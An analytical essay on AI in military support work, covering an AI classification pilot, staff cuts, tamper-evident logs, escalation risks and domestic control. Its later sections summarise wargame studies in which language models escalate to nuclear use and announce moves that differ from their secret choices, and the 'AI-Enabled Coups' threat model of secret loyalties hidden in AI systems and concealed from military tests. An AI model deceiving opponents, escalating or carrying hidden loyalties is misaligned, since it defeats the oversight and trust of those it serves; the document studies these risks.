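In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a trial of ACME, an Air Force system that uses AI to help decide how information should be classified. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the trial will start on a small scale within six months. If it works, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. It is unclear from public descriptions whether an official will have to approve each decision.

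The Air Force has said that the hundreds of officials who make classification decisions use outdated tools, make many errors and often classify too much. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one minute per page, about 1,300 people would need a year to read them. Software could review them much faster, but with a 1% error rate it would mishandle 1.4 million pages.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that AI could reduce misclassification, but could also make those mistakes faster. Classifying too much may keep allies from getting information they need, while releasing too much may let an enemy work out a secret from several pages that are harmless on their own. A wrong entry in a single reference system could also spread to every document whose author relies on it.

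Classification also determines who can discover misconduct. The 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but people without access to a file cannot tell whether someone has broken this rule. In 2019 a whistleblower alleged that White House officials had moved the record of Trump's call with Ukraine's president to a computer system meant for much more sensitive secrets. An AI system that applied the same rules to every document would make such exceptions easier to spot, as long as senior officials could not secretly override it.

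### The dispute over smaller staffs

Benjamin Jensen, a political scientist and Army reserve officer, thinks AI agents can replace much traditional staff work. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, he argues that military staffs still resemble Napoleon's and have grown so large that they struggle to coordinate. Large command posts are also easy to find by their radio emissions and to hit with missiles, as Russia learned in Ukraine. If agents drafted plans and updated estimates, a smaller staff could move more easily and spend the time saved asking what might go wrong.

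Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, compared three designs for a headquarters staff that uses AI agents, using scenarios that included a Chinese blockade and invasion of Taiwan. In the design that did best, people and agents continuously revised the plan in response to each other. Jensen and Strohmeyer still want human experts to verify the recommendations and take over if the network fails. They did not test the designs in a headquarters under attack. The Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, a company with a stake in the findings.

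Emelia Probasco, the source of the comparison between 20 people and 2,000, is more worried. Her Foreign Affairs essay, described in CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), discusses how AI affects military decision-making and human judgment. The risk to judgment is greatest if leaders cut staff to match savings that AI has not yet delivered. Experienced people then leave at once, and the junior officers who remain may let a model write their estimates and never learn to judge whether an estimate is good.

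Jensen shares part of this worry, warning that many users treat AI as a substitute for thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the effect of these tools on how officers think and decide is still unexplored. The disagreement is therefore largely about what happens to the time AI saves. Jensen's smaller staff uses that time to examine plans more closely. If a department uses the time saved as a reason to abolish posts, nobody examines the plans more closely and fewer people are there to object.

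The Pentagon's recent record supports the more worried view. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the department lost more than 78,000 civilians in 2025, about a tenth of the total, and did not consistently analyse the effects. Defense One (2026) reports that the Joint Staff and the agency that audits defence contracts were among those that did not give Congress a required explanation of planned cuts. The department used an "AI-first" overhaul to justify cutting its technical information centre, which keeps its research reports, to 40 civilian posts. It expected to save more than $25 million a year, according to Executive Gov.

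Richards and Arrington propose a compromise in which AI would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while the part that coordinates it and answers for the result would mostly stay. They want the Pentagon to try this in one headquarters first. The plan would protect the lawyers, finance officers and coordinating staff who can formally object. It would do less to protect the analyst who notices something odd while putting together an estimate. A staff with no spare people could also fail if it lost its network or one key officer.

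### Checks lost without AI

Leaders can also weaken legal review by removing or reassigning lawyers. In February 2025 Secretary Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and asked for new candidates for the Navy's post. He said he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. The dismissals showed other military lawyers that they might lose their posts for an unwelcome opinion, although a defence secretary may choose senior advisers and Hegseth had long argued that overcautious lawyers endangered American troops. That September the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, which left fewer to advise commanders.

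Other offices that review decisions also lost people. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the independent weapons-testing office, and that it has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. None of these decisions required AI, but they mean that AI is now entering offices where fewer people are employed to question it and those who remain have more reason to keep quiet.

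### Making automated logs useful

Software could keep a much better record than paper did. A paper file usually contains the final order and perhaps a few drafts. A log can include every draft, the instructions given to the AI, the sources it used, the warnings it displayed, and who dismissed each warning and when. If an officer asked for the same legal opinion five times, the log would show all five versions. It would also show how long a commander spent on a plan before approving it.

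A log is useful only if nobody can secretly change it. One method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The code for each entry depends on that entry and on the code before it:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

Changing entry 50 therefore changes its code and every code after it. If the headquarters sends the latest code to an inspector every evening, the inspector can detect any later change to that day's entries. The method does not show whether an entry was true to begin with or whether someone left something out.

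The rules on access matter as much as the log itself, as Poindexter's use of his safe and the Pentagon's silence towards GAO show. Inspectors general and the relevant congressional committees would need staff with the right security clearances and a legal right to read the logs without permission from the office under investigation. The military would have to keep the logs for years, since investigations often begin long after the event. Some entries could also trigger an automatic notice to overseers. If such a notice had sent Wickham's warning straight to the intelligence committees, locking it in a safe would not have kept it from them.

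Congress has tried something similar with budget documents. In 2022 it required the White House budget office to publish its apportionments online, where anyone could see a footnote like those of 2019. The office took the website down in March 2025, saying it revealed sensitive information, and restored it that August after a court ordered it to. The rule worked only because outsiders noticed the website was gone and could sue.

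Better logs could also make it easier to retaliate against people who object. US law protects service members who take a complaint to Congress or an inspector general, but a commander who can search the logs may be able to work out who opened a file shortly before the complaint arrived. Rules could bar commanders from searching for that purpose and require every search to be recorded, so that an inspector could detect violations.

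People can avoid even a perfect log by talking elsewhere. In March 2025 Hegseth and other senior officials discussed upcoming strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, where some messages disappeared automatically. The public learned of the chat because one of the officials had added a journalist by mistake.

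## Effects on escalation between states

Escalation is a rise in the violence, scope or stakes of a conflict or crisis. Support work affects how quickly leaders learn what a rival is doing, how soon they can respond, and how much of their own preparation the rival can see. It also puts people at risk, and their deaths can turn the public against a war or provoke retaliation. Now that headquarters use language models, support work also affects some of the advice leaders get. Automation changes all of these effects, sometimes for the better.

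### Time for second thoughts

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on a Sunday. Analysts identified the missiles on Monday, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on Tuesday morning. He leaned towards an air strike at first, but after most of a week of secret argument he chose a naval blockade. The useful delay was the time the leaders spent deliberating. The time spent processing the film had no benefit, and software that found the missiles on Sunday would have given Kennedy and his advisers more time to argue.

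However, faster processing can leave leaders with less time to decide if a rival automates too. Suppose they must answer a warning within 60 minutes, and their staff need 40 of those to check and combine the reports, leaving 20 for the decision. Software that does the staff work in 5 minutes gives them 55. But if the rival also automates its planning, fuelling and loading, it can attack sooner, and the deadline may fall to 20 minutes. The leaders then have 15 minutes, less than before either side bought the software, and no government can prevent this by itself.

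A short time can be enough to check a warning if a second source of information is available. Petrov could compare the satellite warning of 1983 with ground radar. Annett and Giordano worry about commanders who lack a second source. If the same system proposes a target and then estimates the effect of the strike, its errors can seem to confirm one another, and the commander may escalate because of them. Annett and Giordano give no measurements, but the remedy is fairly easy, since a commander can ask for an assessment that does not use the system's data.

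### The railway timetables of 1914

The most famous case of logistics narrowing leaders' choices is the mobilization of European armies in 1914. In July, Austria-Hungary was preparing to attack Serbia. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally. To fight, each of these powers had to call up its reservists and take them to the frontier by train. A single German army corps needed 280 trains, according to HistoryNet. The order that started Germany's mobilization, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, is two sentences long.

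Russia's generals had no workable plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, and warned that improvising one would wreck the plan for general mobilization. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization on 29 July. A general was at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg, waiting for clerks to send the order, when the tsar cancelled it after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany. The time it took to send the order had let the tsar reconsider, but his ministers and generals persuaded him to approve it again the next afternoon. The chief of staff had said that once the tsar did so, he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation.

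On 1 August the Kaiser also tried to change his plans. A mistaken telegram from his ambassador in London suggested that Britain would keep France neutral, so he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". The Kaiser still ordered a halt to the move against France, but Moltke soon reversed that order, according to DW's *Helmuth von Moltke*. By then London had cleared up the mistake.

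Historians still argue about whether Moltke was right when he told the Kaiser that the army could not be sent east instead. Hermann von Staab, who ran the general staff's railway department, was outraged when he learned of this answer after the war, and in 1925 he published a book arguing that he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. But Staab was defending his department's reputation, and a reader's summary on the website Weapons and Warfare describes his argument as theoretical, without details of an actual eastern plan. According to HistoryNet, a carefully prepared plan for the east existed. 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) explains that Moltke had cancelled the eastern deployment in 1913, which in effect left Germany unable to fight Russia without also fighting France. Both accounts can be right if the plan HistoryNet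 describes was the one Moltke had cancelled. The trains could probably have gone east, but with a good deal of confusion, because Moltke had given up the means of doing it in an orderly way more than a year before the Kaiser asked.

Whether the timetables caused the war is a separate dispute. A. J. P. Taylor called it a "war by timetable", an idea that Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate in *New Light on 1914?*. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military plans overwhelmed a working diplomatic process, because the continental powers had given very little thought to what a settlement might contain. He adds that it was the danger of war that pushed states to compromise, so diplomacy could not have gone on separately from the preparations. Dale Copeland goes further, arguing that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited one, so the exact order of the mobilizations is a distraction.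 Hamilton, in *War Planning 1914*, also emphasizes decisions by small groups of leaders.

The mobilization timetables of 1914 may have deprived the tsar and the Kaiser, who both hesitated, of halfway measures, without making anyone want a war. Modern planning software could reduce this problem because it can work out new routes in minutes, where the German staff needed a year, but only if someone has maintained the data, trained people and agreements that the other plan requires. A headquarters that trusts its software to replan anything may neglect all three.

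Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which Kennedy had read before the Cuban missile crisis, popularised the belief that timetables caused the First World War. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her explanation mistaken but of considerable value in that crisis.

### Call-ups, stockpiles and hidden preparations

Preparations for war are also a warning to the other side. On 29 July 1914 Moltke wrote to the German chancellor that Russia's and France's preparations would let them mobilize faster, so Germany's position was getting worse by the day. Such a warning is most dangerous when leaders think that whoever strikes first will win. According to Van Evera (1984), Europeans increasingly believed this before 1914, and that wars would be short. To leaders who held these beliefs, a rival's three-day lead looked like a reason to move at once.

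In other cases a warning gives the defender time to prepare. In January 2022 Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Blood spoils quickly and an army on exercise needs little of it, so US officials learned more from this than they would have from another column of tanks. The people who move blood, fuel and reservists thus produce much of the evidence states use to judge each other's intentions.

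Automation can make this evidence harder to read. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any month is 1%. A large movement of supplies comes before 90% of attacks, and also occurs in 2% of the months without one. When the movement occurs, the chance of an attack is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 31%

A 31% chance of war is high enough to justify raising the alert. Suppose the state then adopts forecast-driven or randomized deliveries, of the kind General Reed wants for the US military, and large movements occur in 45% of quiet months. The same calculation now gives a 2% chance of war after a large movement. A rival that knows about the change learns almost nothing from a movement and may miss a real attack. If the rival doesn't know, it will still estimate the chance of war at 31% after each movement, and will do so in nearly half of all months.

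There are two good replies to this. First, supplies that an enemy cannot find are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so the enemy has less reason to try one. Second, the rival's sensors are improving too. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes a theory of "deterrence by detection", in which drones that spot a mobilization early let the defender position its forces in time to discourage the attack. This works best if the preparations remain distinctive. Software may still find a pattern in randomized deliveries, for example because no state sends blood to the front at random, but a model trained on a rival's old habits will give false alarms when those habits change.

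Existing agreements cover only part of this. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building rules, states should announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead. The thresholds are based on the numbers of troops, tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, so a thousand driverless trucks full of fuel would not reach any of them.

### Fewer deaths and longer wars

Deaths among a country's own soldiers make a war harder to defend politically. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the threshold for using force because they make it look less risky. Lin-Greenberg cites research that US presidents, national security officials and the American public are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. That research is about aircraft, though, and it is less clear that voters would notice whether trucks have human drivers.

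An older finding allows a rough estimate. The political scientist John Mueller compared repeated national polls during the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold. As a formula, that is

S = a − 15 × log₁₀(C)

where S is the percentage who support the war, C is the number of casualties so far and a is a constant for each war. If drivers and other support workers are a fifth of the casualties and robots replace all of them, support is higher by only 15 × log₁₀(1/0.8), or about 1.5 points. Halving all casualties would add 4.5 points, and preventing nine in ten would add 15. On this estimate, automating transport alone makes a war only slightly easier to defend at home.

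Casualties in those wars rose over time, so Mueller's figure may partly measure weariness with long wars. Other researchers think the public cares more about whether a war has a good purpose and is likely to succeed. The prospect of losses can also make people support more violence. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), more than half of Americans preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground war expected to kill 20,000 US troops. A country that can send machines instead of troops is less likely to face such a choice.

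Automated supply may matter more because it could let a government fight longer without calling up reservists. Call-ups are politically risky. When Russia announced a call-up of 300,000 in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. By the Congressional Budget Office's count, an American armored brigade of 4,040 soldiers needs about 12,290 people elsewhere to support it. A government that could spare 120,000 people without a call-up could field and support seven such brigades. If automation halved the number of support people, it could field and support eleven.

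So far this is a projection. Ukraine's robots make tens of thousands of supply runs a month, yet RAND found that they do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Armies at war also run short of missiles and shells, which warehouse robots cannot replace. Endurance also helps defenders, because a state that can visibly hold out for a year is a less tempting target than one that will run out of fuel in a week.

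### Losing a machine instead of a person

The best evidence that automation can reduce escalation comes from how states respond to attacks on machines. Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a crewed MC-12, with four people killed. The scenario was otherwise identical.

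All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost, there is a 1 in 35 chance that those three would be exactly the ones that lost a crew. One drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and someone on that team joked about sending Katunia a bill. The teams that had lost people talked about resolve and retaliation, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

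Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose a response on a five-point scale from doing nothing to an air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers saved the pilot. So the difference does not depend only on someone dying. But all of these participants were military personnel, who would advise on such a decision rather than make it.

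Real incidents mostly fit the pattern that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Russia did not visibly respond when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a drone worth $130 million. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World (2022) also credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war.

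A later case is closer to support work. In December 2019 a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed Nawres Hamid, an American contractor who worked as an interpreter. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it two days later. Militia supporters then stormed the grounds of the US embassy in Baghdad, and on 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Many things besides Hamid's death led to the decision to kill Soleimani, but it seems unlikely that the same sequence would have started if the rockets had only broken a translation computer.

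A crew's death makes retaliation more likely, but leaders can still decide against it. At the height of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, and Kennedy did not retaliate. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans. The United States sent a large naval force but did not strike.

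States may also attack machines more often because they expect a mild response, as Lin-Greenberg found in a separate wargame. Suppose each attack on a crewed vehicle has a 10% chance of starting a wider conflict, and two happen each year. The yearly risk is 19%. If each attack on a machine has a 1% chance, ten attacks a year carry a risk of just under 10%, but thirty carry a risk of 26%. A tenfold drop in the risk per attack therefore reduces the total risk only if attacks increase less than about tenfold. Repeated losses can also put people back in danger. One drone team in the wargames planned to protect future drones with crewed fighters.

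In a book on the subject, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Space Daily. They let states hurt each other without killing anyone. The robot cargo boats that the US Army wants in the Pacific could have this effect. China might be more willing to sink one than a crewed boat, and the United States might be less likely to retaliate. The danger is that the two governments disagree about how serious the loss of an uncrewed boat is, particularly if a garrison was waiting for the fuel it carried.

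### Language models in simulated crises

Military headquarters already use AI to draft options for commanders, so researchers have tested what language models recommend in fictional crises. No state is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models that are now long out of date. In each game, copies of one model played eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten games for each of three opening scenarios. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began without a conflict.

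Nuclear attacks were rare for most of the models. GPT-3.5 chose them in 0.21% of its actions in the neutral scenario, which came to about one attack per game because the eight nations together take hundreds of actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose them in about 7% of its actions. This suggests that the training greatly reduces how often a model chooses nuclear attacks, and that an armed force should be careful about a supplier who offers to remove it.

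In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

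At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic strike on the rival's homeland. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne points out that the deadlines came with different stories, which may explain some of the change. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it seem far more restrained than it was.

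The game also included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without notifying the opponent. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. In two of the three cases where a model reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed it there from a lower level. Friction can therefore cause escalation as well as slow it down.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put them to eight models as multiple-choice questions with different countries in the leading role. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, and nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8% of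 answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

| Study | What the models did | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Played eight nations for 14 turns | None to 0.21% of actions for models with safety training, about 7% for one without |
| Payne | Led two rival powers until one won | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answered single questions | Under 2% of answers |

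These rates are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). Reaching 95% would require about a 9% chance per choice. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, in which a rival responds, positions get worse and someone has to win. The models also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study.

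For a headquarters, the inconsistency of the answers may be a bigger problem than their average. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers who put the same question to the same model could therefore bring their commander very different advice. Models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31% of the time) than when they advised the United States (about 10%). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

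These rates may well not hold in a real crisis. Payne's models played leaders with scripted personalities, and some scenarios warned them that an opportunity might not come again. The multiple-choice questions left out obvious moves such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. An officer using a real system would give it documents and instructions that could make it more or less cautious. None of the three studies gave people the same test, so they cannot show that models are more aggressive than the officers they would advise. Jensen and colleagues do cite a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

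The studies are more useful for showing what an armed force should test. It could run its own configured system through the same crisis many times, with and without a deadline, and give the same crisis to its officers. It could see how often the system's list of options leaves out a concession. Payne's models never chose a concession in 21 games, and a commander who never sees that option is less likely to think of it.

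### Separating support from weapons

Automated weapons can cause escalation even if support work stays the same. In 2003, Patriot batteries on automatic settings hit friendly aircraft, and a battery that makes a similar mistake with another state's aircraft may start a fight before any leader knows about it. The effect of automated support is easier to isolate in a scenario where people still aim and fire every weapon and only the work behind them is automated.

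If militaries automated logistics and support work but not combat, the problem of 1914 would remain, because it came entirely from planning and transport. The problem with signals would also remain, because a rival watches trucks and depots for signs of an attack whether or not the missiles are autonomous. A language model could still include a nuclear threat in a general's list of options. But most of the political effect of lower casualties would disappear, because it depends mainly on taking pilots and infantry out of danger.

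Losing a machine would still provoke a somewhat milder response than losing people. The aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's games was unarmed and gathering intelligence, so the games are probably better evidence about driverless supply trucks than studies of armed drones are. They are weaker evidence about armed robots, whose loss might leave soldiers undefended.

Some effects arise only when both weapons and their supply are automated. An autonomous gun that people must reload every 48 hours stops firing if they stay away, but with automated resupply it could keep firing through a ceasefire if its owners failed to communicate the ceasefire to it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require a way to switch off the gun, but it would not cover the vehicle that brings the ammunition or the forecast that triggered the delivery, unless governments defined the reported US-China understanding on human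 involvement much more precisely.

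## Effects on control of the armed forces at home

Governments use troops at home for many lawful purposes, including flood relief and enforcing court orders. The worry is that a leader who no longer needs willing drivers, clerks and soldiers could also use armed force unconstitutionally or against peaceful opponents.

Human Rights Watch (2012) warned, before today's AI existed, that autonomous weapons could give a dictator an army that never refuses an order. It listed rulers and plotters who had lost power because troops would not fire on the people, including Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt.

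### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that replacing people with AI could remove a check on rulers. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can limit a ruler by refusing to work. Sufficiently advanced AI could do that work instead. If the AI obeyed one person, that person could seize power with very few supporters, or could stay in office and ignore the courts and the legislature. Strikes would then achieve little, because AI could replace the strikers. The ruler could eventually replace the original supporters too.

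The report describes three ways to get such control. A leader could openly have government AI built to obey the leader personally. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that appears to serve the state. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

A head of state might need only the first of these. Davidson told Filan in episode 46 of AXRP (2025) that a US president could present robots' obedience to the commander-in-chief as the normal chain of command, perhaps during a crisis with China. That would take political strength, but not secrecy or a brilliant AI strategist. Davidson thinks it would violate the Constitution's intent, but he is not confident that the text forbids it, since it wasn't written with a robot army in mind.

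An AI company would have a harder time because it would have to hide the loyalty from the military's tests, and from better tests that someone might run on a stored copy years later. Davidson also expects armed forces to use hundreds of different AI systems, which would be hard to bring under one party's secret control. Putting supply, targeting and budgeting on one platform, as the Pentagon is doing with Maven, reduces that obstacle.

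Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with only 10% of machines loyal to the plotters if the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers of support software, because doing nothing looks like the cautious choice. Suppose a fuel system locks all its pumps whenever two authorities give conflicting orders. Plotters who fuelled their vehicles the night before could still drive to the capital, but the units that would have stopped them would have no fuel to get there. A safer design would need a rule, agreed beforehand, about whose orders count in a dispute.

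### Which premises have moved since April 2025

The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. No model had reached that level across all three when the report came out. Models have since become much better at hacking and long technical tasks. Davidson expected strategic planning to improve later than coding or mathematics, because a developer can check a proof automatically but cannot easily check whether a political plan would have worked.

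Military use of AI has moved faster than the law. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Forethought, where Davidson works, notes that the US military reportedly used the AI model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in the war with Iran. A recent executive order also gives parts of the US government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This is much less than the exclusive access the coup argument describes, but no such arrangement existed in 2025. Forethought adds that no specific rules govern general-purpose AI in the US military, so it is still unsettled whether such a system should obey its commander or the law when the two conflict.

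Competition between states could push armed forces to automate before they have dealt with the loss of human checkpoints. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will come to see it as irresponsible to keep human operators when machines are faster. It also suggests that each country might do best by insisting that its adversaries keep people in control.

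Physical work has changed least. Ukraine's ground robots still need people to steer, load and repair them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites a survey in which top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to automating every human occupation until 2116. An occupation presumably consists of its tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no firm view. The survey also predates much of the recent progress.

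### What a seizure of power needs from support workers

Fuel handlers who refuse to work can do much more to hinder a long crackdown than a quick coup, because a coup needs little supply. Suppose 5,000 soldiers move on a capital in 500 vehicles that each burn 60 litres of fuel a day. They need 30,000 litres a day, about one large tanker load, and most of the first day's fuel is already in their tanks. At the same rate, a regime that has to keep 200,000 soldiers on the streets needs 40 such loads every day, along with food, spare parts and wages.

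The key factor is how long each service keeps running without its staff. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Service | What the plotters need from it | Days it lasts if the staff stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Trucks and robots in working order | 2 |
| Fuel | Full tanks | 3 |
| Pay | Wages on the next payday | 15 |
| Intelligence | An up-to-date list of people to arrest | 20 |
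| Communications | Orders that reach their own units | 30 |

If the seizure takes one day, no worker's absence matters. A crackdown that takes two weeks runs into trouble on the third day, when the trucks start to break down, unless the leader can replace the mechanics. Automating the pay office would not help that leader. To rule indefinitely without willing workers, a leader would have to automate every service in the table and the factories that make the spare parts. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who took power by force but had to hand it back because too much of society would not cooperate.

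A leader can stop worrying about strikes by support workers only when software and robots can run the service that a strike would stop first. Armed forces are automating in roughly the opposite order, starting with office work and intelligence, while repair still depends on skilled workers. For now, mechanics and fuel handlers can obstruct a long crackdown.

Intelligence is the most worrying exception. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. Software that reads messages and tracks phones could do much of this work with a small staff. Forethought warns that cheap data processing could allow a government to prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale. Such software could also identify strike organisers before a strike begins, so automating surveillance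 can make refusal harder even in services that still depend entirely on people.

People who report for work can also obstruct orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and special forces set off for parliament by helicopter. A colonel at the command that controls the restricted airspace over Seoul withheld clearance because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. This delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, until army headquarters overruled him. Lawmakers voted to end martial law a little over an hour after the troops landed. Other commanders also refused orders or carried them out slowly, so the colonel was not solely responsible for the outcome, but 40 minutes was a large part of the time available. A program that checked only for a valid military code would have cleared the helicopters in seconds.

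### Partial automation and the power of technicians

Replacing most of a workforce can make the remaining workers harder to do without. If 5% of an army's fuel handlers refuse to work, the others can pump nearly as much as before. But if the army automates fuelling and keeps only 5% of the handlers, as technicians who repair the pumps and hold the passwords, a walkout by all of them may leave the army without fuel within days.

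Uncrewed equipment often needs a large staff. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. A leader can threaten these workers, as General Krymov threatened the railway workers at Luga, but a specialist working under threat can leave a fault that no soldier standing nearby would recognise.

Automation also means that a leader has to win over fewer people. Paying 2,000 clerks a million dollars each would cost $2 billion, while paying 20 technicians the same amount each would cost $20 million. The leader can also choose those 20 for their loyalty years in advance. Each technician has more power than a clerk had, but the group may be a weaker safeguard, especially if everyone in it owes the job to the same person. The technicians would also lose their power, perhaps suddenly, once AI could maintain the systems by itself.

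Software can also obey the wrong person if it is hacked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated force could let the attacker control the force as well as disable it. A foreign state might secretly take over a single system that had replaced 2,000 supply clerks, which it could not do with the clerks themselves. People who can still run the depot by hand protect an elected government against such a takeover.

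### Soldiers, rivals and false reports

If armed forces automate only support work, people still carry the rifles, and a leader still has to persuade enough soldiers and police. The United States has more than 700,000 state and local police officers in addition to its troops. Davidson argues that most of them may stand aside, as they have in many successful coups. But he also says that US troops are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, which makes them less likely to mistake a plot for the new government. Automated support alone would probably help a leader keep power more than it would help anyone seize it.

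Critics can also say that refusal was never reliable enough to be worth protecting. The Reichsbahn's staff ran the deportation trains. Syria is a more recent example. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that even Bashar al-Assad had to consider that his troops had a breaking point. Many Syrian soldiers did desert, but Russian aircraft and foreign militias took over much of the fighting, and Assad stayed in power for another twelve years. A ruler may not need robots to replace unwilling soldiers if an ally will send forces. Refusal did eventually matter in Syria, where Assad fell less than two weeks after the army stopped fighting in late 2024, but by then hundreds of thousands of people had died.

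Automated systems could also be built to follow the law more strictly than people do. Forethought proposes this and adds that AI is in principle easier to audit than people.

Rivals inside the state, including courts, legislatures, opposition parties and other parts of the armed forces, would also have AI and could use it to expose a plot. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems and considers this one among the most pressing, accepts that commercial competition and greater transparency may keep power spread out. Davidson answers that access to a clever adviser does not confer authority. A judge's AI cannot install itself on robots that the executive controls, even if it can write an excellent opinion. This reply is convincing for a robot army under one command, but less so for support work in the United States, where contractors run many of the systems and governors normally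 command the National Guard, the states' part-time forces.

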